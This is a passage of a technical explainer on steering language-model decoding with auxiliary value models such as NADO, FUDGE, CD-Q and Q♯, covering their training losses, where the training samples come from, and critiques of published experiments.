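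The tree doesn't explain these results. With rewards of 0 and 1, the mean value is R, and the soft value rises whenever R rises, so both rules rank tokens in the same order. They differ in how strongly they favour the better token. Take two tokens that lead to success 90% and 60% of the time. At η = 0.1, mean-value guidance multiplies the odds in favour of the better one by 20, and soft-value guidance by 1.5. If the success probabilities are 2% and 1%, mean-value guidance multiplies the odds by 1.1 and soft-value guidance by 2.0. Mean-value guidance therefore changes the odds a lot when the model was likely to succeed anyway and very little when success is rare. This is an inefficient use of KL, and it may account for part of the gap in the table.

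It also fits Zhou and colleagues' results on GSM8K. As they lowered η, the KL divergence of mean-value guidance rose steeply, while that of Q♯ stayed more stable. In theory, as η falls, the soft-value multiplier levels off at the ratio of the two success probabilities, which is the exact rule for a yes-or-no oracle. The mean-value multiplier keeps growing until the model always takes the token with the highest predicted R.

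In the same experiment, mean-value guidance at low η was less accurate than the unguided model. Exact mean values could not have caused this, so the cause was probably errors in the learned values, magnified by the small η. Q♯ was far from exact too. At η = 0.1, exact soft-value guidance would solve a problem more than 99% of the time even if the base model solved it only 1% of the time. No auxiliary model is likely to achieve this on new problems, since it would almost have to be able to solve them itself. The table therefore compares two learned approximations, which differ in training as well as in formula. Q♯ used a different loss function and gathered some of its training data with the guided model, while the mean-value methods use squared error on a fixed dataset.

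In another of their tests, the two values performed equally well. A GPT-2 model had to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint, but it had learned in training to pick a first branch at random and follow it to the end. Guidance with either value raised accuracy to nearly 100%. Once the model has chosen a branch, the outcome is almost certain, so the soft value and the mean value are almost the same.

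### The soft value is harder to estimate

The average of ten sampled rewards is an unbiased estimate of the mean value. Estimating the soft value means averaging exp(r/η) and then taking a logarithm, which makes the estimate too low on average. A small η makes the estimate worse because a few high rewards dominate the average. Eight samples from the right branch of the tree would include no success 66% of the time, and the estimate would then be 0, although the true soft value at η = 0.1 is 0.70. With a single success, the estimate would be 0.79.

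Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) faced this difficulty in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, where they estimated the soft value of each training prompt from eight samples. They used η = 0.5 to smooth the estimates and η = 0.001 to train the model. They also showed that the bias shrinks quickly with more samples, provided the base model has a reasonable chance of solving the problem.

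When the reward is 0 or 1, an auxiliary model can learn R, which avoids the logarithm during training. The soft value can then be computed from R for any η. When the reward is graded, R is not enough to compute the soft value, so the model must learn either the average of exp(r/η) for one chosen η or, as Zhou and colleagues propose, the whole distribution of rewards that could follow a prefix.

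## Auxiliary models that learn the guidance

An auxiliary model predicts R from the prefix, which avoids summing over every continuation. But its training data contain only finished texts and the oracle's judgements of them, so there are no measured success probabilities for prefixes to use as training targets. NADO has a simple solution, and most of the alternatives change only one or two of its steps.

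### NADO step by step

For a yes-or-no oracle, Meng and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Draw complete texts from the base model. For the keyword task, they drew 32 sentences for each list of keywords.
2. Run the oracle once on each finished text to get a label of 1 or 0.
3. Give that label to every prefix of the text, from the empty prefix to the complete text. A sentence of 20 tokens becomes 21 training examples with the same label.
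4. Train the auxiliary model to predict the label from the prefix, using cross-entropy as the loss. If the model's prediction is R̂, the loss is −ln R̂ for a label of 1 and −ln(1 − R̂) for a label of 0. A prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the oracle accepted the text and 2.30 if it didn't.
5. To write a new text, run both models on the current prefix, multiply each token's base probability by its R̂, rescale the products to add to one, and draw a token.

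The auxiliary model can be small. For the keyword task, a four-layer network guided GPT-2 Large, and running both models takes at most twice as long as running the base model alone. Meng and colleagues set the weights of the auxiliary model's output layer to zero before training. Every token then has the same score at first, so the guided model starts out identical to the base model. Their loss also includes a penalty for breaking the consistency condition.

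Step 3 looks like a mistake. The NeurIPS sentence about the football player failed, so all its prefixes get a label of 0, including the empty prefix, from which the base model can still succeed.

### Why copying the label works

The base model generated the rest of every sampled text that begins with a given prefix, so these continuations follow that model's distribution. By the definition of R, their average label is R, so each label is an unbiased estimate of R. The estimate is very noisy because each label is either 0 or 1, with variance R(1 − R).

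Training on these labels leads to the right answer. Averaged over the texts that share a prefix, the cross-entropy is

−R ln R̂ − (1 − R) ln(1 − R̂)

Its derivative with respect to R̂ is (R̂ − R) / (R̂(1 − R̂)), which is zero only when R̂ = R. (The NADO paper prints 1 − R̂ in place of 1 − R in the second term, but its conclusion requires 1 − R.)

In the earlier A/B example, the predictions that minimize the loss are therefore the exact success probabilities: 0.1 after A, 0.6 after B and 0.3 for the empty prefix, even though every label is 0 or 1.

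The proof assumes unlimited samples and a network that can output any number for each prefix. In practice, most long prefixes occur only once in the training data, and a large enough network could memorise their labels. The network estimates R only to the extent that it gives similar prefixes similar predictions, which moves each prediction towards the average outcome of texts with similar openings.

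The 21 copies of a label also come from only one verdict, so they are much less informative than 21 separate samples, but they are still worth using. Zhou and colleagues trained Q♯ on either one prefix from each sampled continuation or all of its prefixes. Using all of them raised accuracy from 80.5% to 82.3% on GSM8K and from 64.5% to 67.4% on MATH. Each test used a tenth of the benchmark's training set, or roughly 750 problems, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, although testing both versions on the same problems makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

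The proof also requires that the continuations be sampled from the base model. Meng and colleagues didn't quite meet this condition in the keyword task, because at each step they sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 80% of the probability. Strictly speaking, their auxiliary model learned the success probability of this truncated version of the base model.

### NADO on CommonGen

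CommonGen is a benchmark in which a model must write a sentence using a given set of everyday words, in any order and any grammatical form. Meng and colleagues tested NADO on the benchmark's 993 development word sets. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large in two ways, one with the keywords as input and one that taught it only the style of the sentences.

As a control, they also tested a system that had only the warm-up phase, in which the auxiliary model is trained to make the guided model imitate accepted texts. This system has the same extra parameters as NADO but has never learned to predict success. In the table, coverage is the share of the requested words that appear in the output, and BLEU-4 measures how much the output overlaps with human-written sentences, using sequences of up to four words.

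| System | Coverage | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model given the keywords | 87.0% | 23.5 |
| With warm-up only | 90.2% | 24.8 |
| With NADO | 97.1% | 30.8 |
| With warm-up and NADO | 95.9% | 30.3 |
| Base model not given the keywords | 8.5% | 3.9 |
| With warm-up only | 79.7% | 20.9 |
| With warm-up and NADO | 96.1% | 26.2 |

When the base model was given the keywords, the warm-up alone raised coverage by 3.2 points and BLEU-4 by 1.3, while NADO raised them by 10.1 and 7.3. So most of the improvement came from learning to predict success, not from the extra network. The gain in BLEU-4 matters because a system could raise coverage by inserting the keywords anywhere. On a scale from 1 to 3, the average overall score from human raters rose from 2.37 to 2.47, compared with 2.56 for human-written sentences.

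The lower half of the table is a harder test because the keywords reached the system only through the auxiliary model. Coverage still rose from 8.5% to 96.1%, but BLEU-4 stayed below the best result in the upper half.

Exact guidance would have given 100% coverage, so the auxiliary model still made errors. With the smaller GPT-2 Base as the base model, coverage rose by a similar amount, from 76.8% to 85.5%, but BLEU-4 rose by only about one point. Meng and colleagues reported no error bars for these automatic scores because repeating the generation would have taken too much compute.

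When the base model saw the keywords, the warm-up made the final result slightly worse. *DiNADO* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a revision of NADO, describes a flaw that may explain this. The warm-up imitates accepted texts, which trains only the guided model's token probabilities, and these stay the same if every R̂ is multiplied by the same constant. The warm-up can therefore leave the predictions on the wrong scale, which the next phase has to correct. DiNADO splits the output into an overall scale and relative scores that add to one across the vocabulary, so that the warm-up affects only the relative scores.

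These 2022 results used a base model from 2019, but more recent work has guided much larger models. Zhou and colleagues raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1% by guiding it with a 1-billion-parameter auxiliary model, and to 64.1% with a 3-billion-parameter one. The gains were smaller for Llama 3 70B, whose accuracy rose from 45.6% to 46.4% with the 1-billion-parameter model and 46.7% with the 3-billion-parameter model.

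### Prefix classifiers and squared error

FUDGE used almost the same loss a year before NADO. Yang and Klein trained their classifier on prefixes of labelled texts and gave each prefix the label of the whole text. The main difference is that NADO takes its texts from the base model, while FUDGE trained its formality classifier on an existing collection of formal and informal sentences.

In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) write FUDGE's loss with a probability as the label instead of 0 or 1. If a style classifier gives a finished sentence an 80% chance of being formal, every prefix of that sentence gets the label 0.8. The best prediction for a prefix is still the average label of its continuations, and the labels are less noisy because they aren't rounded to 0 or 1.

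Cross-entropy doesn't work for a reward of 3.1 or −7. Mudgal and colleagues use squared error instead, in a method they call CD-FUDGE. For each sampled text, the loss is

½ Σ (V(prefix) − r)²

where V is the prediction, r is the reward of the finished text, and the sum runs over the text's prefixes. For a given prefix, the average of (V − r)² is equal to (V − mean value)² plus the variance of the reward over continuations. The variance doesn't depend on V, so the loss is lowest when V is the mean value. Mudgal and colleagues prove, under regularity assumptions, that gradient descent on these noisy targets converges to a stationary point of the loss that uses the true values.

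With rewards of 0 and 1, squared error and cross-entropy both lead to R, but they weight errors differently. If the auxiliary model predicts 0.02 where R is 0.01, and 0.51 where R is 0.50, squared error penalises both errors equally. Cross-entropy penalises the first about 16 times as heavily as the second. This suits guidance better, because the first error doubles a token's weight and the second changes it by 2%.

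Zhou and colleagues compared the two losses on mathematics problems. After one round of training, cross-entropy reached 82.3% on GSM8K and squared error reached 81.4%. On MATH, the figures were 67.4% and 65.4%. The differences are about seven problems on GSM8K and about fifteen on MATH, so this is only modest evidence for cross-entropy.

### Does one reward misstate a prefix's value?

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, argue that this kind of regression is flawed. The value of a prefix is the expected reward over all its possible continuations, but the loss compares each prefix with the reward of the one text that followed. They say this "forces all prefix states to share the same supervision signal" and ignores how much each prefix contributed to the result.

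They are right that the targets are noisy, since texts that begin the same way may earn different rewards. This noise does not by itself bias the predictions, because the prediction with the lowest loss is the average of those rewards. If the base model wrote the continuations, that average is the value Hu and colleagues want.

They propose a different loss that averages the predictions along a text before comparing them with the reward:

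(average of V over the text's prefixes − r)²

This does not determine the value of any unfinished prefix. If every text has T tokens, the predictions for unfinished prefixes can be anything, as long as the prediction for each complete text is T · r minus the sum of the predictions before it. The average is then r for every text, and the loss is zero. One such solution predicts 0 for every unfinished prefix, which would give no guidance until the last token.

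The true values usually don't minimise this loss either. If we treat the A/B model's texts as two tokens long, an accepted text that begins with A has true values of 0.1 after A and 1 at the end. Their average is 0.55, which gives a loss of 0.20. Training would move the predictions away from the true values.

The loss could still produce useful guidance. Another solution with zero loss sets each prediction to

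value of the prompt + T · (change in value caused by the latest token)

In the two-token example, this gives −0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. The difference between these numbers is exactly T times the true difference between A and B, although the numbers themselves are not success probabilities. Guidance based on them would rank the tokens correctly but be T times as strong, which could be corrected by lowering the guidance strength. However, the loss does not favour this solution over the useless ones, so if training tends to find it, the reason must be something in the network or the optimiser.

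The experiments fit this reading. Hu and colleagues compared the two losses on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, steering every token and scoring the responses with a separate reward model. With Qwen3, the average score for responses to harmful requests was −6.5 without guidance, 13.0 with per-prefix regression and 16.3 with the aggregate loss. On general instructions, the scores were 1.8, 3.1 and 5.5. The aggregate loss also did better with Llama. Each test used 100 prompts, and both the training rewards and the test scores came from the Skywork family of reward models. Predictions from the aggregate loss also vary more from token to token, so they steer more strongly at equal guidance strength, which might explain part of the gain.

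Hu and colleagues also tested whether the predictions could locate bad passages. They inserted the phrase "Banana elephant purple." into responses and measured how far the predictions on those tokens fell below the predictions elsewhere. When the phrase was halfway through the response, the drop for Qwen3 on one dataset was 4.8 standard deviations with the aggregate loss and 1.3 with per-prefix regression. When the phrase was at the start, the drops were 2.1 and 5.2 respectively.

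This test measures the contribution of individual tokens, not the value of a prefix. The nonsense phrase stays in the text, so the expected reward should remain lower after it. The comparison includes those later prefixes, so an accurate forecast of the reward could score badly. Hu and colleagues also found that per-prefix regression gives nearly constant predictions after the first few tokens, which they treat as a failure. It may be one, but true values also change little once the quality of a response is clear.

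Their training data are also a problem for both losses, because the responses came from existing datasets and not from the model being guided. Even perfect per-prefix regression would therefore have learned how well other writers tend to finish a response.

### Learning from the next prediction

Noise in the labels comes from using a single continuation. CD-Q, Mudgal and colleagues' alternative to CD-FUDGE, avoids this by using the auxiliary model's own predictions one token later. For an unfinished prefix, the target is

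Σ p(t | prefix) · V(prefix + t)

with the sum running over every possible next token t. For a finished text, the target is its reward. Each update moves V towards its target while treating the target as fixed. Reinforcement learning calls this bootstrapping.

In the NeurIPS example, if the predictions one token later are correct, the target for "We" is its true value, 0.22, whereas a sampled label would have been 0 or 1.

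CD-Q can also learn from texts that the base model didn't write. The sum uses the base model's probabilities, so the target reflects how the base model would continue a prefix, even if the prefix came from another source. However, training requires running the base model on every prefix and predicting a value for every possible next token.

Errors in the auxiliary model's predictions carry over into the targets. If the model wrongly predicts 0.9 after "We look" instead of 0.7, the target for "We" rises to 0.26. Rewards enter only at the end of a text, so information about them must be passed back towards the beginning. In a table with a separate entry for each prefix, updating every entry once would pass it back by just one token. A neural network can spread it faster by generalising, but it can spread errors in the same way. Zhou and colleagues avoid bootstrapping for this reason and describe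 it as notoriously unstable with deep networks. Mudgal and colleagues note that a simple modification of CD-Q has been proved to converge.

Zhao and colleagues describe a version for the soft value. It replaces V with log W, where W is the average weight, and trains log W for each prefix to match the logarithm of the average W after one more token drawn from the base model.

### Learning the whole distribution of rewards

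For graded rewards, Q♯ can divide the range of rewards into bins and train the auxiliary model to output a probability for each bin. The loss is −ln of the probability the model gave to the bin containing the observed reward. As with the other losses, the best prediction for a prefix matches the rewards of the base model's continuations, in this case their full distribution.

The average of exp(r/η) can be computed from this distribution, so η can be chosen after training. The mean of r isn't enough to compute it. For example, the mean on the right branch of Zhou and colleagues' tree is 0.05, which could mean that every continuation earns 0.05 or that one in twenty earns 1.

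The bins must be narrow compared with η. With a bin width of 0.1 and η = 0.1, two rewards at opposite ends of the same bin should have weights that differ by a factor of 2.7, but the auxiliary model can't distinguish them.

When rewards are either 0 or 1, two outcomes are enough, and the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. Q♯ therefore used essentially the same loss as NADO in the mathematics experiments.

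### Contrastive twist learning

Zhao and colleagues call the weight of a prefix a twist. The ideal twist is R for a yes-or-no oracle and W for a graded reward, up to a constant. Their method, contrastive twist learning, compares prefixes that occur in texts from the target distribution q* with prefixes of the same length that the current twists favour. It doesn't use a label for each prefix.

For each length, let π be the distribution that multiplies the base probability of every prefix by its current twist ψ and rescales. The loss is KL(q*||π), summed over all lengths, and its gradient is

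E over π [∇ ln ψ] − E over q* [∇ ln ψ]

Descending this gradient raises the twists of prefixes that are more common under q* than under π and lowers the twists of those that are less common, until the two distributions match.

In the A/B example, 20% of accepted texts begin with A and 80% with B. If both twists start at 1, π is the base model, which begins 60% of texts with A and 40% with B. The first update therefore lowers the twist for A and raises the twist for B. The distributions match when B's twist is six times A's, because 0.6 × 1 and 0.4 × 6 are in the ratio 20 to 80. The exact success probabilities, 0.1 and 0.6, have the same ratio. The method learns only this ratio and can't recover the probabilities, but guidance needs only the ratio.

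If the oracle answers yes or no, the base model's accepted texts are exact samples from q*, and truncating them gives the prefixes. When accepted texts are too rare, Zhao and colleagues reweight other samples to approximate q*. They chose this order of the KL divergence because it becomes very large if π assigns almost no probability to prefixes that lead to accepted texts. They hope this will keep poor early learning from ruling out promising prefixes.

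They also describe an older method called SIXO, which trains a classifier to distinguish prefixes of q* samples from prefixes of base model samples. With equal numbers of each, the classifier's ideal odds are the prefix's probability under q* divided by its probability under the base model. Multiplying the base model's probability by this ratio therefore gives the probability under q*. The ratio equals R(prefix)/R(prompt), which is 1/3 for A and 2 for B.

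### Scoring the whole vocabulary or one token at a time

Guidance needs a score for every token that might come next. NADO's auxiliary model scores every token in the vocabulary in one pass over the prefix. Another design appends a candidate token to the prefix and outputs a single score for the result. This lets all the layers of the network process the candidate before scoring it, but a simple implementation would need a separate run for each token in the vocabulary.

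Zhou and colleagues reduced that computation in two ways. They scored only the 20 tokens that were most likely under the base model, which in preliminary tests worked about as well as scoring all of them. They also scored all 20 in a single run of the network, by placing the candidates together after the prefix and changing the attention so that each candidate could use the prefix but not the other candidates.

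With this arrangement, scoring candidates separately was slightly more accurate than scoring the whole vocabulary, at 82.3% against 81.4% on GSM8K and 67.4% against 66.4% on MATH, again after one round of training. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the candidate design works better because it does more computation per token. Another possible reason is that a sampled text gives a label only for the token that came next, so in the vocabulary-wide design the scores for all the other tokens at that position get no label from that text.

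A shortlist can also leave out the token that matters most. In the NeurIPS task, "NeurIPS" may rank far below twentieth when the base model is writing about football, so the auxiliary model would never score it, however much that token would raise R. An output over the whole vocabulary is therefore safer for rare keywords. In mathematics, a sensible next token is more likely to be among the base model's top 20.

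Hu and colleagues score only ten candidates, but their auxiliary model is as large as the base model. They estimate that guiding every token adds about ten times the computation needed to run the base model alone. They therefore also tested guiding only some tokens, and found that guidance worked best where the base model was most uncertain about the next token.

### Exact calculation with a simpler model

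GeLaTo (2023), as Lu and colleagues summarise it, trains a hidden Markov model to imitate the base model. At each step, a hidden Markov model is in one of a fixed number of hidden states, which determines how likely each token and each next state is. The probabilities of everything that follows depend only on the current state, so dynamic programming can calculate exactly how likely this simpler model is to include all the required keywords. GeLaTo calculates this probability for each possible next token and multiplies it by the base model's probability for that token.

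The simplest case has only one state. Suppose every token has a 1% chance of being the keyword, whatever came before it. With n tokens left to write, the chance that the keyword appears is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 39% for 50 tokens, 10% for ten and 1% for one. The guidance divides the probability of writing the keyword next by this chance, so it multiplies that probability by about 2.5, 10 and 100 respectively. It has little effect when many tokens remain, but if the keyword is still missing at the last position, it rules out every other token.

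This is why Lu and colleagues can say that GeLaTo achieves perfect control over keywords. Even if the hidden Markov model imitates the base model poorly, the calculation gives zero weight to any token that would end the text without a required word. NADO can't guarantee this, because a neural network may give such a token a small positive score. A poor imitation makes GeLaTo's estimate of R less accurate, which affects where the keywords go and how natural the sentence sounds.

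The keywords are used only in the calculation, so a new list doesn't require new training. The same calculation works for other rules that need only limited memory to check, such as a limit on length or a banned phrase, but not for a reward model or a neural style classifier. Lu and colleagues say that hidden Markov models don't scale as well as neural language models, which limits how closely they can imitate a large base model.

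## Why the training samples come from the base model

A training text consists of a prefix (the roll-in) and a continuation (the roll-out), which different models can write. The oracle then judges the whole text. Training "on the base model's own samples" means that the base model writes both parts, which matter for different reasons. The roll-out determines what the auxiliary model learns, because R is the base model's own chance of success, and another model's chance could be quite different. The roll-in determines which prefixes the estimate is accurate for, because a network learns most about the kinds of prefix it sees most often. More data can correct for using the wrong model to write the roll-in, as long as every relevant prefix sometimes appears, but not for using the wrong model to write the roll-out.

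### When another writer finishes the text

Suppose someone trains an auxiliary model for the A/B example on text by human writers. These writers handle A openings well, so the oracle accepts 60% of their texts that begin with A and 20% of those that begin with B. For the base model's texts, the acceptance rates are 10% and 60%.

The auxiliary model learns the human figures correctly. Guidance then gives A a weight of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and B a weight of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the guided model chooses A 82% of the time. If the base model finishes the text without further guidance, the acceptance rate is 0.82 × 0.1 + 0.18 × 0.6 = 0.19. That is worse than the 0.30 with no guidance and much worse than the 0.50 with exact guidance of the first token.

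Good guidance later in the text can hide this mistake. If the scores after the first token were exact, every text would pass, but 82% of them would begin with A, compared with 20% under q*. The KL divergence from the base model would be 2.09 nats, although 1.20 would have been enough.

Even the base model's own samples can teach the wrong probabilities if someone changes the proportion of accepted to rejected texts. Yang and Klein did not balance the two classes when they trained their metre predictor, and they thought that doing so would probably have improved it. Balancing helps a classifier detect a rare class, but it also changes the probabilities it predicts. In the A/B example, discarding rejected texts until half of the remainder are accepted would raise the learned probability of acceptance from 0.1 to 0.21 after A and from 0.6 to 0.78 after B. B's advantage would fall from a factor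 of 6 to 3.8, and the guided model would choose A 28% of the time instead of 20%. This error is easy to undo, because balancing multiplies the odds of acceptance by the same known number at every prefix.

The sampling settings also count as part of the base model. A higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, lowers R for a prefix that needs a long and precise continuation.

### The formality comparison of 2022

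The experiment usually cited in support of training on base-model samples is a translation task in the NADO paper. Meng and colleagues took MarianMT, a Spanish–English translation model, and guided it towards formal English when translating transcripts of casual conversations. They measured BLEU against fluent rewritten translations and used a separate classifier to estimate how formal each output was.

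| System | BLEU | Average formality |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT alone | 16.98 | 0.45 |
| MarianMT with FUDGE | 17.96 | 0.51 |
| MarianMT with NADO | 20.84 | 0.54 |

They attribute NADO's lead to the training data. FUDGE multiplies a probability estimated from one distribution of text by a probability estimated from another, while NADO learns from the model it guides. The theoretical point is right, as the A/B example shows. But Meng and colleagues call their explanation of the scores a conjecture, and the two systems differed in much more than who wrote the training texts:

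| | FUDGE | NADO |
|---|---|---|
| Training texts | English sentences about entertainment and music | MarianMT's translations of 10,000 of the Spanish conversation texts |
| Number of texts | About 105,000 | 80,000 (eight per Spanish text) |
| Labels | Formality labels from the dataset | Yes-or-no verdicts from a formality classifier |
| Input | The English prefix | The English prefix and the Spanish text |
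| Network | An LSTM, an older recurrent design | A three-layer transformer decoder that shares MarianMT's encoder |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with a penalty for breaking the consistency condition |

The Spanish input may matter most, because it largely determines how a translation model finishes a sentence. If the speaker trails off into "uh" and repeats a phrase, the translation will probably do the same, and a network that reads the Spanish can predict this as early as the first English word. Yang and Klein assumed that formality is independent of the Spanish meaning. Even if they had trained their FUDGE classifier, which did not see the Spanish, on MarianMT's own translations, it would have had to average over every Spanish sentence that could lead to the same English prefix.

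The subject matter also differed, because NADO's training texts, unlike FUDGE's, came from the same collection of conversations as the test. The sample counts are also less comparable than they look, because the eight translations of a Spanish text were usually identical.

A revised version of NADO, published by Lu and colleagues in 2024, raised average formality from 0.53 to 0.59 and BLEU from 20.76 to 21.06 when guiding GPT-2 Large on the same task. Both versions learned from the base model's samples, so changing the auxiliary model's design can shift formality by twice the gap between FUDGE and NADO. But BLEU rose by only 0.3, which leaves most of NADO's 2.9-point lead over FUDGE unexplained. Lu and colleagues repeat the mismatch explanation but don't test it separately.

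A fair test would train NADO twice with the same network, classifier and loss, once on MarianMT's translations and once on human translations of the same Spanish sentences, so that only the source of the translations differed.

FUDGE also needs no more detailed supervision than NADO, since Yang and Klein used whole-text labels, just as NADO does. The NADO paper misleadingly says that FUDGE "leverages external token-level oracle to train a discriminator". Needing such an oracle would be a serious limitation, since nobody can say whether an unfinished sentence will turn out formal. Meng and colleagues may have meant the trained FUDGE classifier, which does score prefixes. They write that they loaded "the same oracle" and used only its outputs for complete sentences.

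FUDGE learned from outside text for some tasks, but for poetry and topic control, Yang and Klein trained the predictors on 10 million samples from GPT-2 Medium, the model they were guiding. The poetry task nearly separates the two roles, because GPT-2 wrote the training continuations but the test prompts were lines from Shakespeare's sonnets, which look nothing like typical GPT-2 output. The share of couplets that met all the requirements still rose from 0 to 44%. So the predictors worked on unfamiliar prefixes, at least for metre, rhyme and sentence endings, which depend more on sounds and punctuation than on subject or period.

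Training on text from the wrong source does less damage to an auxiliary model than to a model that writes the output. Yang and Klein also trained T5, another language model, on the same entertainment and music sentences to rewrite MarianMT's output. Average formality reached 0.96, but BLEU fell to 7.87 because the rewrites lost the meaning. In FUDGE, those sentences affected only the scores, and MarianMT still supplied the words.

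The model's own samples can also be poor training data for a model that writes text. On the topic task, Yang and Klein fine-tuned GPT-2 on its own samples and found that it often repeated the given topic words. They suspect that the fine-tuning amplified repetition already present in the samples. The auxiliary model learned from the same samples without this problem because it was trained to predict what GPT-2 would write next, not to imitate it.

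### Prefixes the base model rarely writes

Sampling complete texts from the base model gives the right roll-out, but the base model then also writes all the prefixes. The guided model will write different ones, which is the purpose of guidance.

For exact guidance, the difference follows from the definition of q*:

q*(prefix) / p(prefix) = R(prefix) / R(prompt)

This ratio can't exceed 1/R(prompt). If the base model succeeds 30% of the time, the guided model produces any given prefix at most about 3.3 times as often as the base model does, so base-model samples should cover the guided model's prefixes fairly well. If the base model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a prefix with R = 0.5 becomes 500 times as common. If the base model writes such a prefix once in 10,000 texts, the guided model writes it once in 20, but a training set of 10,000 base-model texts would contain only about one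 example of it.

Errors in the auxiliary model make this worse, because guidance steers towards prefixes whose scores are too high. Suppose every possible next token leads to success 10% of the time, but the auxiliary model has seen too few examples of one rare token and scores it 0.9. If the base model picks this token 1% of the time, the guided model picks it 8% of the time. If the auxiliary model had instead scored it 0.01, the guided model would pick it only 0.1% of the time. The guided model therefore picks overestimated tokens much more often than underestimated ones, even if the auxiliary model makes both errors equally often.

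The average error on base-model samples can miss this problem, since the rare token appears in only 1% of them. Zhou and colleagues make this criticism of earlier methods that train only on base-model data, because an estimate that is accurate on that data may not stay accurate during guided decoding.

A test by Mudgal and colleagues may show a loss of accuracy on unfamiliar text. They trained CD-FUDGE and CD-Q on Reddit conversations to predict a reward model's scores for helpful and harmless replies, then tested whether the predictions could pick the better of two complete replies in Anthropic's dialogue data. A complete text has no continuation, so its value is its reward and the choice of roll-out doesn't matter. The reward model's accuracy on the test pairs was 70.9%, compared with 62.9% for CD-FUDGE and 63.1% for CD-Q. Mudgal and colleagues blame noisy training data. Unfamiliar text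 is another plausible cause, since only the reward model had been trained on Anthropic's dialogues.

### Guided prefixes with base-model endings

Zhou and colleagues deal with the two roles separately in Q♯. The guided model writes the prefix, and the base model finishes the text. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Combine the current auxiliary model with the base model to form a guided model.
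2. Pick a random position in the text. The guided model writes up to that position.
3. The base model writes the rest.
4. Score the finished text, and give its reward to the prefixes that end after the switch.
5. Add these examples to those from earlier rounds, and train the auxiliary model on the whole collection.

The idea comes from DAgger, a method published in 2011 for teaching a program to imitate an expert. A program trained only on situations the expert encounters may not learn to recover from its own mistakes. DAgger therefore lets the program act and collects the expert's advice on the situations that result. In Q♯, the base model's completions replace the expert's advice.

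The base model should finish each training text, even though the guided model writes the whole text in actual use, because the auxiliary model learns the success rate of whichever model writes the completions. With exact guidance in the A/B example, the guided model succeeds every time after either A or B. An auxiliary model trained on its completions would learn a success probability of 1 for both, and multiplying the base probabilities by 1 leaves them unchanged. The next round's guided model would therefore be the unguided base model, with an acceptance rate of 30%. Scores learned from guided completions make sense only as a further adjustment to the guided model that wrote them, not as a replacement for its guidance.

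Step 4 leaves out prefixes from before the switch for the same reason. Suppose the exactly guided model writes the first token and the base model writes the rest. Half of these texts pass, so giving their labels to the empty prefix would train the auxiliary model to predict 0.5 for R(prompt), when the true value is 0.3.

The method also corrects overestimates efficiently. In the earlier example, the overrated token appeared in 1% of the base model's texts, but it would appear in 8% of the guided prefixes that extend past that point. The base model would fail after that token 90% of the time, which would lower its score. The method is less effective at correcting underestimates, because the guided model avoids those tokens.

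Zhou and colleagues address this in a version of Q♯ designed for mathematical analysis. At the switch, it picks a token uniformly at random before the base model takes over, so even an underrated token gets tried. They prove that this version's average shortfall from the best possible trade-off between reward and KL shrinks as the number of rounds grows, at worst roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true distribution of rewards and that the training procedure keeps up with the new data. The bound is also proportional to the number of possible tokens, which for a language model is in the tens of thousands. The result therefore supports the way the data are collected but gives little indication of how many rounds a real system needs. In the experiments, the base model chooses the token at the switch instead.

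In those experiments, a second round raised accuracy from 82.3% to 83.5% on GSM8K and from 67.4% to 68.5% on MATH. Zhou and colleagues saw no major improvement after that. With roughly 750 problems in each test, the model solved about nine more problems on GSM8K and eight more on MATH, too few to rule out chance.

The gains may not come from guided prefixes either. The second round adds new examples to the first round's, so the auxiliary model also trains on more data. A better control would have added the same number of texts written entirely by the base model, but the published ablation has no such run.

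A small gain is still about what we would expect, because Llama 3 8B already solved most GSM8K problems without guidance and Q♯ stayed close to that model. Zhou and colleagues also observe that guided and unguided solutions usually begin alike. Guided prefixes should matter more on tasks where the base model rarely succeeds, but we can learn little about such tasks from these experiments.

### Outside prefixes with base-model probabilities

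CD-Q can learn from texts that the base model didn't generate, because its targets are averages of the predictions one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities.

To see how this corrects the roll-out, suppose that A is always followed by X or Y, and that the oracle accepts AX and rejects AY. The base model writes X 10% of the time after A, so R(A) = 0.1. The human writers write X 60% of the time. Copying the labels of their texts teaches 0.6. CD-Q learns from the finished texts that AX is worth 1 and AY is worth 0, and then sets the target for A to

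0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1

This value is correct even though none of the training texts came from the base model. Label copying does not correct for the source of the texts. Mudgal and colleagues prove that CD-FUDGE converges when the completions are sampled from the base model, and they trained it on such completions to get the best performance.

CD-Q still needs suitable prefixes. If the human writers never wrote Y after A, the data would contain no evidence that AY fails. The auxiliary model might predict 0.5 for AY, and the target for A would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, almost as wrong as the copied label. Outside texts therefore have to include the mistakes that the base model tends to make, and carefully edited writing may contain few of them.

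Another option is to keep the copied labels and reweight the outside texts by how likely the base model was to write them. This also gives the right average in principle, but it becomes unreliable when a few texts get most of the weight.

### Moving an auxiliary model to another base model

If R is specific to one base model, the auxiliary model should become out of date when that base model is replaced. Yet Yang and Klein list it as an advantage of FUDGE that the base model can be swapped for any other with the same tokenization. In an experiment that comes close to testing this, they used the same formality classifier to guide two versions of MarianMT, one as released and one fine-tuned on the conversation data. With the released version, formality rose from 0.45 to 0.51 and BLEU rose by about one point. With the fine-tuned version, formality rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and BLEU rose by only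 0.15. This shows that one auxiliary model can be useful to two base models. But neither version had supplied the classifier's training data, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse guidance gets when an auxiliary model is moved from the base model that supplied its data to another.

Mudgal and colleagues (2024) tested transfer more directly. They trained CD-Q for PaLM 2-XXS, the smallest model in their experiments, and used it without retraining to guide two other PaLM 2 models. The transferred CD-Q performed about as well as best-of-K, the strongest baseline, both with a reward for longer replies and with a reward for helpful and harmless ones.

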